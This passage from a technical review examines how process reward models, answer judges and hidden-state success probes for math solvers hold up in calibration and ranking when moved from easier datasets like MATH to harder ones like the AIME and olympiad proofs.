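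Math-Shepherd has the smallest AIME error for every solver, as the objection predicts. But its error for Qwen-2.5-7B rises from 0.03 on MATH to 0.45 on the AIME, so a PRM whose labels come from continuations can be almost perfectly calibrated on MATH and still be poorly calibrated on the AIME. A clean test would need a PRM trained on the fraction of successes, whereas Wang and colleagues also used hard labels for Math-Shepherd. At this solver's AIME accuracy of 9 percent, hard labels could account for an excess of up to 0.43.

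Math-Shepherd's low error for the two reasoning models overstates how well it is calibrated. For R1-Qwen-7B, about 70 percent of the PRM's squared error on MATH problems comes from scores that are too low. Wang and colleagues trained their models on sequences of at most 512 tokens, and the PRM seems to give lower scores to longer chains of reasoning. Success is rarer on the AIME, so scores that were too low on easier problems end up closer to the truth there, even if the PRM doesn't adjust for difficulty.

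The two papers disagree about how large the errors are. For R1-Qwen-7B on the AIME with the Qwen PRM, Park and colleagues report an ECE of 0.51 and Ma and colleagues report 0.77. Binning can't fully explain the gap, because the Brier score, which uses no bins, also differs (0.41 and 0.72). Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval as fairly well calibrated without any correction, whereas Ma and colleagues find it about as overconfident as the Qwen PRM. Neither paper explains the difference, but the two teams may have combined the step scores differently, which can change the size of the errors considerably. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, since in both papers the Qwen PRM's error rises on the AIME for every solver except Llama-3.2-1B in Park and colleagues' results.

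### A judge of final answers on problems the solver fails

The objection about the target doesn't apply to Agnihotri and Kapoor's value model, because they ask it directly whether a finished solution's final answer is correct. They call the model a judge and ask it each question twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in opposite orders, and average the two results to get $p$. They then adjust it:

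$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The best fit to the 1,024 labelled MATH answers was $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$. Since $a$ is close to 1, the adjustment roughly multiplies the odds by 0.57, which lowers a raw probability of 0.5 to 0.36.

The judge carried over well to a new solver, Qwen3-1.7B, on all 5,584 MATH training problems, where its scores were slightly too low and the ECE was 0.074. On the 1,758 problems that the solver had got right in at most three of eight attempts, the ECE was 0.11. That equals the gap between the average score of 0.28 and the 17 percent of answers that were right, so the scores must have been too high across nearly the whole range. Correcting for the lower share of right answers, 17 percent compared with 36 percent in the calibration data, would multiply the odds by a further 0.36, but the constants are frozen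 and can't make this adjustment.

The choice of problems probably made the judge look worse. Suppose the judge gives two problems a score of 0.5 each, but the solver succeeds on one 90 percent of the time and on the other 10 percent. The scores are calibrated over the pair. If researchers keep only the problem that the solver usually fails, the same score is 0.4 too high. Any value model without information about the solver's strengths will seem overconfident on problems selected because that solver failed them. The AIME results don't have this bias, since the organisers set the questions without reference to these solvers.

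Agnihotri and Kapoor also used the judge's scores as the reward for training the solver. The solver wrote eight answers to each problem, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. On the full set of problems, this worked about as well as rewarding answers that matched the answer key: the solver's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent with the judge and to 76.9 percent with the key. In a shorter run on only the hard problems, MATH500 accuracy reached 74.1 percent with the judge and 75.3 percent with the key. The 1.2-point gap could be chance, because the researchers trained only once with each reward and the 95 percent interval runs from 2.9 points higher with the key to 0.5 points higher with the judge. However, the solver's accuracy on the training problems over the last ten steps was also lower with the judge, at 19.6 percent compared with 23.0 percent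 with the key.

A narrower margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers explains the results better than the judge's overconfidence, which the researchers blame for the shortfall. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, where the answer key would have given 1 and 0. Overconfidence that raised all eight rewards in a group by the same amount would not affect training, which depends only on how each reward differs from the group's average.

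Part of the 0.41 was deliberate, because the reward in this run included partial credit for the steps before the first error. A wrong answer with a score of 0.2 and half its steps correct received a reward of 0.4, half of it from partial credit. In a third run, the researchers gave wrong answers partial credit but used the key to score right answers, and the solver reached 75.7 percent, at least as high as with the key alone. The judge's low scores for right answers, only 65 percent of which received more than 0.5, were therefore probably at least as harmful as its high average.

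### Frontier models' own forecasts

All the solvers discussed so far have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Several 2026 studies cover much larger models, but they measure the confidence a model states in its own answers and use no separate value model. Their results may not apply to trained PRMs, but they are relevant to whether greater ability corrects overconfidence.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence, defined as average stated confidence minus accuracy, grows as questions get harder. The experiment varied difficulty by changing how close an answer had to be to count as right, and the questions were not specifically mathematical. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence on a scale where level 5 means about 95 percent. At that level,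 the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, while other models were severely overconfident. The paper concludes that size and reasoning ability alone don't produce good calibration.

The gap was far larger on research problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's forecasts with its results on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's average forecast was a 62 percent chance of success, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The model chose the conjectures itself, which may have widened the gap, since a model that picks problems it expects to solve will also pick those whose difficulty it underestimates. The forecasts were still somewhat informative. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

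## Ranking solutions to harder problems

A PRM that overestimates success on AIME questions may still be useful for choosing between solutions, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores. Value models trained on easier problems usually improve the choice among finished solutions to harder ones. They are less reliable at finding the wrong step in a solution, and they can seriously harm results when a search uses them at every step to discard unfinished solutions.

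### Evaluators trained on easier problems

The most encouraging evidence comes from Sun, Yu and colleagues' *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They divided the MATH problems into easy ones (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They trained a solver and a value model, which they call an evaluator, on only the easy problems and tested both on all levels of MATH500. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so an evaluator might handle harder problems than it was trained on.

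Their preferred way of using the scores was weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $r_i$ is its score. Majority voting is the same procedure with every score set to 1.

With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a solver with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5 percent on MATH500. Majority voting over 256 solutions from a solver of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, reached at most 46.0 percent. The larger number of solutions may explain part of the gap, but weighted voting also beat majority voting when both used the same number of solutions, and by a wider margin on the hard levels. This doesn't prove that the evaluator ranked solutions better on hard problems than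 on easy ones, since majority voting leaves more mistakes to correct on hard problems.

Weighted voting also did better than best-of-N, where a single overrated solution can lead to a wrong answer. In weighted voting, a wrong answer with one solution scored 0.9 loses to a right answer with two solutions scored 0.5 each.

The evaluator was less useful as a training reward on hard problems. Sun and colleagues first trained a solver with rewards only for correct final answers to easy problems, and it solved 14.1 percent of the hard test problems. When they added the evaluator's step scores and the hard training problems, it solved 14.9 percent. With a second set of training data, the same additions raised the score from 15.3 to 16.0 percent. MATH500 has about 260 hard problems, so each gain is about two problems and could easily be chance.

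These results are now mostly of historical interest. The 34-billion-parameter solvers got between a quarter and a third of MATH500 right on a single attempt, and the hard problems came from the upper difficulty levels of the same dataset as the easy ones.

A newer result on finished solutions supports the same conclusion. Agnihotri and Kapoor looked at groups of eight answers to the same problem in which only one answer was right. Their judge scored the right answer highest in 59.3 percent of these groups, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. The judge's scores were too high on problems the solver mostly failed, so it ranked answers usefully on difficult problems even where its probabilities were wrong.

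### Finding the first wrong step

The benefit from choosing among solutions depends on both the solver and the value model. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests value models on their own, using 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. Of these, 400 are for GSM8K problems and 1,000 each are for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared all steps correct. The model being tested must identify the same first wrong step, or judge that all steps are correct when the experts did.

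The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $A_e$ on solutions with an error and $A_c$ on solutions without one:

$$F_1=\frac{2A_eA_c}{A_e+A_c}.$$

A model can't score well by marking every solution correct, because it would then have $A_c=1$ and $A_e=0$, which gives an F1 of 0.

In the first results, all but one of the models did worse on the two olympiad sets than on GSM8K, and most PRMs' scores fell further than those of general language models prompted to write a critique. A PRM from Skywork dropped from 0.71 on GSM8K to 0.21 on Omni-MATH. The score of Zheng and colleagues' PRM, which was trained on human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, fell less. The table compares these results with newer ones from Agnihotri and Kapoor and from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

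| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.479 | 0.295 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.708 | 0.536 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| PRM trained on human step labels | 0.682 | 0.626 | 0.507 | 0.443 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.811 | 0.773 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 0.816 | 0.799 | 0.736 | 0.737 |
| GPRM-14B | 0.747 | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
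| o1-mini, prompted | 0.932 | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.824 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B loses 0.166 in F1 between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, and the judge loses 0.079. The F1 of GPRM-14B, which writes out an analysis before each verdict, doesn't fall, because its accuracy drops from 93 to 78 percent on solutions without an error but rises from 62 to 73 percent on solutions with one. GPRM-14B also reads the later steps before it judges an earlier one, so a search can't use it to score a partial solution until the solver has completed that solution.

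F1 depends on more than ranking. Researchers have to choose a cutoff below which a PRM's score marks a step as wrong, so scores at the wrong level can lower F1 even if their order is perfect. Zheng and colleagues chose Skywork's cutoff to suit GSM8K, which may explain part of the collapse in its F1 on harder sets. Without any labelled examples, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge had an F1 of 0.858 on GSM8K and 0.705 on OlympiadBench. After they used 100 labelled solutions to calibrate its scores and set the cutoff, the two F1s were 0.816 and 0.736, which narrowed the gap by almost half.

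Longer solutions are another reason for the fall. Solutions without an error average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. A model that judges each step correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would approve 77 percent of these GSM8K solutions and 64 percent of the OlympiadBench ones. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does slightly worse on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench, even though Omni-MATH solutions are shorter. The human labels are also less certain on hard problems. The first three annotators agreed on 67 percent of the GSM8K solutions with an error and on 48 percent of those from Omni-MATH.

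Measuring a PRM's ranking against final answers can make it look worse on harder problems even if it judges every step correctly, because more solutions reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. In the annotations, the share of correct-answer solutions with a wrong step was 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. Suppose a PRM gives 1 to every flawless solution and 0 to every other, and that all solutions with wrong answers contain an error. On Omni-MATH, 48.2 percent of the solutions with correct answers would then score above every solution with a wrong answer and the rest would tie with the wrong ones, so the AUROC would be $0.482+0.518/2$, or 0.74. On GSM8K it would be 0.98. Best-of-N selection wouldn't suffer as long as at least one candidate was flawless.

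### Olympiad proofs

Scores on ProcessBench are a poor guide to how well a model finds errors in longer proofs by stronger solvers. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and paid experts to grade every step. At finding the first error, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 0.37, down from 0.78 on ProcessBench, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.33. GPT-5 scored 0.70. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

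The two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. Most problems in *Hard2Verify* are open-ended, whereas most in ProcessBench have a single final answer. Hard2Verify's graders also rejected any step that lacked sufficient justification, which is a stricter standard than the one used to label the Qwen PRM's training data.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, isolated the effect of training data by training the same 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same method, once on human step labels from MATH solutions and once on proofs whose steps were labelled by Lean, a proof-checking program. The MATH-trained model did better on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.75. The Lean-trained model did better on proofs of IMO-level problems. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong proofs, was 66 percent, compared with 57 percent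 for the MATH-trained model and 50 percent for guessing. When picking the best of several proofs, the MATH-trained model did little better than a random choice, while the Lean-trained model improved as the number of proofs grew.

A good ProcessBench score therefore doesn't guarantee that a small model can rank proofs. Leading general models do well on both tests. Claude Fable 5.1, which was not specially trained for the task, scored an F1 of 0.85 on ProcessBench and a balanced accuracy of 85 percent on the IMO-level proofs.

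Selection among finished proofs can be accurate if the verifiers are strong and the acceptance rule is strict. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested three versions of one large model as verifiers on 300 proofs, most of them hard to judge. The most permissive version accepted half the proofs, including about a third of the incorrect ones. The final system therefore used only the other two and accepted a proof only when all their judgements were favourable. Of the 25 proofs it accepted, 23 received the full 7 points from an independent jury.

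### Search through unfinished solutions

Best-of-N spends the same effort on every solution, including those that go wrong in the first line. Step-level beam search tries to save that effort by discarding poor solutions early. It has two settings, the number of candidates $K$ and the number of survivors $b$. With $K=64$ and $b=8$, the search runs as follows:

1. The solver writes 64 different first steps.
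2. The value model scores them, and the search keeps the best 8.
3. The solver writes 8 different next steps for each survivor, which makes 64 partial solutions again.
4. Scoring and selection repeat until the 8 survivors are complete.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this search with plain sampling, in which the solver writes the same number of complete solutions without guidance. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. The comparison gives the search an advantage, because the solver writes eight candidate steps for each one kept.

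The table shows how many percentage points ahead or behind the search is for a solver based on DeepSeekMath 7B. One pair of columns is for an outcome reward model that also scores unfinished solutions, and the other is for a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. In the last two rows, the training data excluded the tested level.

| Test problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
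|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With one solution, guided search is ahead at every level, so the scores contain useful information about partial solutions. With 32 solutions, it is behind at every level. For the outcome model, the deficit on level 5 grows from 23.9 points to 32.8 when level 5 is missing from the training data. For the PRM, the deficit grows by only 1.3 points, but it was already larger than the outcome model's. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels weakened the PRM. The value model isn't the only cause of the extra loss on unfamiliar problems,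 because they also trained the solver without the missing level, which probably left fewer good partial solutions to find.

To trace the failures, Yu and colleagues ran the search with 64 candidates and 8 survivors, guided by the outcome model. They had the solver finish every candidate several times (16 for MATH problems) and counted a candidate as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the solver if no candidate was valid at some step, and to the value model if valid candidates existed but the search discarded them all. The value model accounted for 77 to 89 percent of failures, depending on the solver and dataset. Its share was 81 percent for level 5 problems missing from training and 80 percent for MATH as a whole.

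That share probably overstates the value model's errors on the hardest problems. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor, each with a success probability of 0.002 per attempt. With sixteen attempts per candidate, about two candidates will look valid by luck. There is a 65 percent chance that some candidate looks valid but none of the eight survivors does. The method would then count this as a value model error, even though no other choice of eight would have been better.

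Other evidence against the value model is harder to dismiss. Yu and colleagues replaced the strict choice of the eight highest scores with a random draw that favoured high scores only slightly, so that a candidate scored 1 was about 11 percent more likely to be kept than one scored 0. The random draw kept at least one valid candidate more often, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on level 5 problems missing from training. A likely reason is that the eight highest-scoring candidates are often versions of the same idea. If the value model overrates that idea, all eight fail, whereas a random draw preserves more variety.

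### One choice or many

Sun and colleagues found that evaluators helped on harder problems, while Yu and colleagues found that similar models did harm. The size of the jump in difficulty can't explain the different results, because the jump was smaller in Yu and colleagues' study. They trained on levels 1 to 4 and tested on level 5, whereas Sun and colleagues trained on levels 1 to 3 and tested on levels 4 and 5, a larger jump but to easier test problems.

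Errors in a value model's scores do more harm when the search method uses the scores more often. Weighted voting and best-of-N use them once, after all the solutions are complete. Beam search uses them at every step to choose which partial solutions to keep, and it can't recover one it has discarded. If each selection has a 95 percent chance of keeping a valid candidate, the chance of still having one after ten selections is only about 60 percent.

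The two studies also measured different things. Coverage counts plain sampling as successful if any of the 32 solutions is right, even if nobody could tell which one. That is appropriate when a program can check each solution, as unit tests do for code. Someone who has to submit a single answer without a checker will sometimes miss a right solution among the samples, so a search with lower coverage may still match plain sampling on accuracy.

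Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured accuracy on 23 mathematics datasets with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solver and the Qwen PRM. On average, at least one of eight solutions was right for 79.8 percent of problems. Best-of-8 selection with the PRM reached 72.7 percent, majority voting 71.4 percent and the best beam search 71.9 percent. The beam search took far more computation than best-of-8, and its slightly lower accuracy was not a significant difference. Best-of-8 selection beat majority voting by only 1.3 points out of a possible 8.4.

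In the same experiments, the PRM's scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which its training covered, than on the other datasets. The correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues interpret the lower correlation at earlier steps as a weakness of the PRM, but some of the difference is unavoidable because later steps can still change the outcome. For example, if half of partial solutions have a 70 percent chance of success and the other half have a 30 percent chance, even predicting those chances exactly gives a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcomes.

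A search with few candidates can still be worthwhile. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a single selection in which one candidate is right and the rest are wrong. Let $\Delta$ be the right candidate's advantage in true quality and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the errors in the scores. The largest number of candidates for which their model predicts a benefit is

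$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ of 2.33 allows 16 candidates, and a ratio of 1.5 allows only 4. If a value model distinguishes good steps from bad ones somewhat less clearly on harder problems, it may therefore support a much narrower search. The limit is conservative because real problems often have several right candidates. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic, a search guided by the Math-Shepherd PRM with 16 candidates per step improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single unguided solution. They didn't test larger searches, so these gains are compatible with the losses Yu and colleagues found at 32 solutions.

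All of these search experiments used solvers from 2023 or 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger solver writes more valid candidates, which should make fatal pruning rarer on a given problem, but developers will also give it harder problems. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) tested newer solvers on recent AIME and Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament problems. Its method, Gambit, stops unpromising solutions and uses the computation saved to start new branches from high-scoring ones. Gambit consistently beat a method that only stops unpromising solutions. With a 4-billion-parameter solver, the gain on the 2025 AIME was 3.3 points, or one question in 30. Both methods rely on scores for unfinished solutions, so the comparison doesn't show whether unguided sampling still overtakes guided search when the solver is strong.

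## Success probes on the solver's internal states

A success probe is fitted to one solver and only has to predict that solver's success, whereas a process reward model may have to score solvers other than the one used to produce its labels. A probe can still fail on harder problems, where fewer answers are right and the same internal pattern may mean something else. In the tests so far, probes trained on easier mathematics usually rank answers to AIME questions fairly well, but their probabilities are badly miscalibrated for solvers that rarely succeed.

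### How to build a probe

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues built probes for solvers that write long chains of reasoning and often reach several answers before settling on one. They proceeded in four steps:

1. The solver writes out its reasoning for up to 1,000 training problems. The researchers discard chains that hit a limit of 30,000 tokens.
2. A program starts a new stretch wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", which usually marks a fresh attempt.
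3. A second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the answer each stretch reaches and compares it with the reference answer. The result is the label. Stretches without an answer join a neighbouring one.
4. The researchers fit a small classifier to predict the label from the solver's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the stretch.

Most answers in the easier training sets are right, so Zhang and colleagues multiply the loss on right answers by a factor $c$ to balance the two classes. A probe that fully minimises this loss outputs $c$ times the true odds that an answer is right. For the solver R1-Llama-8B on MATH, $c$ was about 0.6, which would turn a true probability of 0.8 into a score of 0.71. They chose $c$ and the other settings mainly by the probe's accuracy on held-out data, which doesn't guarantee calibration.

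The same method can be applied to the solver's hidden state at other points. Before the solver writes anything, its hidden state reflects only the problem, so every attempt gets the same score and the probe can't choose between solutions. Partway through, the probe predicts whether the coming answer will be correct, while after the answer it judges the one given. Zhang and colleagues compared probe results at different points within each stretch of reasoning for R1-Llama-8B on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 79 percent at the end, and was 14 percent lower a tenth of the way through and 10 percent lower at the halfway point. Calibration was best earlier, with ECE reaching its minimum of 0.03 about 60 percent of the way through.

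A probe that appears to predict success may only be checking an answer the model has already stated. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) cut a model's answers to logic questions just before the line that gives the final answer. In 56 percent of the answers, the reasoning before the cut had already stated the correct conclusion.

### From textbook problems to the AIME

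Zhang and colleagues then tested their probes on other datasets, including KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. Each table cell gives the AUROC followed by the ECE for R1-Llama-8B.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
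| Logic puzzles | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.07 |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On the AIME, the GSM8K-trained probe has an ECE of 0.25 and the MATH-trained probe has an ECE of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on older AIME questions. The GSM8K-trained probe is also worse at ranking answers than the AIME-trained one.

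The AIME test set has only 30 questions, all from 2025, for which R1-Llama-8B's chains contained 323 answers. The accuracy, precision and recall of the AIME-trained probe imply that only about 12 percent of these answers were right. Since the ECE is never smaller than the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, the MATH-trained probe's average score was at most 0.40 on the AIME, compared with about 0.70 on MATH. The probe therefore gave lower scores on harder questions, but if its errors were mostly overestimates, the scores fell only about half as far as they should have.

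The logic-puzzle probe shows the clearest gap between ranking and calibration. It ranks AIME answers as well as the AIME-trained probe does, but its ECE is three times as high. In its training data, 44 percent of answers were right. If its average score stayed at 0.44 on the AIME, that average would be 0.32 too high, close to the measured error of 0.31. Correcting for the change in base rate would divide all the odds by about six, which would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.14 but leave the AUROC at 0.81. Small differences in AUROC mean little, because answers to the same question are correlated, and the standard error would be about 0.04 even if all 323 answers were independent.

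The AIME-trained probe's probabilities are also not useful, despite its good AUROC. Its Brier score is 0.11, which is worse than the score of about 0.10 it would get by predicting 12 percent for every answer.

R1-Llama-8B is the worst case among the six solvers that Zhang and colleagues tested. The table below orders them by their share of correct AIME answers, again calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and DeepSeek trained the other five.

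| Solver | AIME answers right | ECE, trained on AIME | ECE, trained on MATH | AUROC, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 12% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 15% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 31% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 42% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 53% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

The MATH-trained probes' calibration error falls steadily as the solver's AIME accuracy rises, and for the two best solvers it is no worse than that of a probe trained on AIME questions. A change in the base rate of correct answers would produce this pattern. Between 68 and 84 percent of the MATH training answers from the five R1 models were correct, so the base rate changes less for a solver that also does well on the AIME. The probes' AUROC does not rise or fall steadily with the solver's AIME accuracy.

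The logic-puzzle probe for R1-Qwen-1.5B supports the same explanation. Only 21 percent of the answers in its training data were right, which is close to the solver's 15 percent on the AIME, where the probe's ECE is 0.05. On MATH and GSM8K, where most of the solver's answers were right, the probe's ECE is 0.34 and 0.36. The probe is much better calibrated on the hardest set than on the easy ones, although its AUROC on the AIME is an unremarkable 0.68.

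A probe that consistently overestimates or underestimates success causes problems when a developer uses a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Llama-8B's reasoning on MATH as soon as the probe gave an answer more than a 0.85 probability of being correct, which saved 24 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. They didn't try this on the AIME, where a probe that overestimates success would stop the solver at wrong answers more often.

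Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a smaller loss of calibration in a similar test. They trained probes on the solver's hidden state just before the final boxed answer, using 3,999 MATH problems, and tested them on 145 questions from the AIME and the AMC, the easier contest that leads to it. With Qwen3-8B as the solver, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.083. The best score based on the solver's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.27.

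They also tested a version of the solver trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe ranked this version's answers even better, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the probe's ECE was higher, at 0.143. After recalibration, the solver's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE of 0.125. Pooling the two contests probably raised the AUROC, since a probe can improve its AUROC just by distinguishing AMC questions from AIME questions.

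Probes may lose less calibration on the AIME than process reward models do. For R1-Llama-8B, Park and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.48 with the Qwen PRM, compared with 0.28 for the MATH-trained probe. The comparison is rough because the PRM scored partial solutions and the probe scored answers.

### Forecasts before the first word

A probe can also predict success from the question alone. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's hidden states separately for questions it later answered correctly and questions it got wrong, then scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. The line found using trivia questions predicted success on questions about cities, notable people and Olympic medals, but its predictions were close to chance on the math problems in GSM8K.

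In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on mathematics. They read the hidden state at the last few tokens of the prompt and tried every layer. They labelled each problem either by the share of sampled attempts that succeeded or by whether the most common answer among five attempts was right.

One test compared how well probes on the solver's internal states predict difficulty for people and for the solver itself. It used about 4,000 AMC problems with difficulty scores estimated from the results of large numbers of students. Probes predicted these scores with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the solver, but predicted the solver's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64.

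Part of this gap comes from the labels. The student scores are based on many test-takers, while the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, are based on five attempts per problem. Human difficulty is also easier to predict from a problem's wording, and a model that only counts words reached 0.72 to 0.74 at this task. Still, the probes for the solver's own success predicted its failures better than the student scores did, so these probes measured more than human difficulty.

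GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons. Its accuracy on MATH rises with more reasoning, while the probe's average AUROC over three datasets falls. The table also includes AMC results, which are not part of that average.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, MATH | AUROC, average | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
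| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 is weaker evidence than it looks. About four fifths of it comes from the 30 AIME questions. The solver got only two of those wrong at high effort, so the AUROC of 0.38 depends on where the probe ranked those two. AUROC didn't fall on the 5,000 MATH test problems. The decline from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 AMC problems is more convincing.

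A small neural network averaged 0.76 at high effort, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the information in the hidden state harder for a linear probe to read. But that recovery also comes from the two missed AIME questions. On MATH and GSM8K, the network did worse than the linear probe.

A simpler reason is that success depends less on the problem once the solver can solve most problems by reasoning. Suppose that with little reasoning, a solver succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of the problems and 10 percent of the time on the rest. A forecast that gives these exact probabilities has an AUROC of 0.90. If more reasoning raises them to 95 and 80 percent, a forecast that gives the new probabilities has an AUROC of only 0.67, because the remaining failures happen mostly by chance, on problems the solver usually gets right.

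A small study of two other solvers fits this explanation. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave each solver increasing token budgets on MATH problems that it hadn't solved at once. The share that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0 to 79 percent, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10 to 12 percent. Simple facts such as a problem's topic and difficulty level predicted Gemma-4's success perfectly on 16 test problems. They predicted Ministral-3's success, which depended on how long it reasoned, with an AUROC of only 0.69 on 17 test problems.

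Reasoning length is a poor guide to success. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that students find hard, even when it solves them reliably.

Probes trained on one dataset often transfer badly to others when the solver reasons at length. The next table gives the probes' AUROC on the MATH test problems.

| Solver | Trained on MATH | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on older AIME questions |
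|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Training on harder questions therefore doesn't produce a probe that works on easier ones, although the AIME training set had only about 600 questions, a tenth as many as MATH. The MATH-trained probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an AUROC of 0.90 on the AIME, but the solver got only three of the 30 questions right, so we can't judge transfer to the AIME from these experiments.

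### Difficulty or correctness

A probe that reads the solver after it has started writing may still be recognising easy problems rather than good solutions. Bulut separates the two by splitting the pairs of right and wrong attempts behind the AUROC. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the pairs come from the same problem,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

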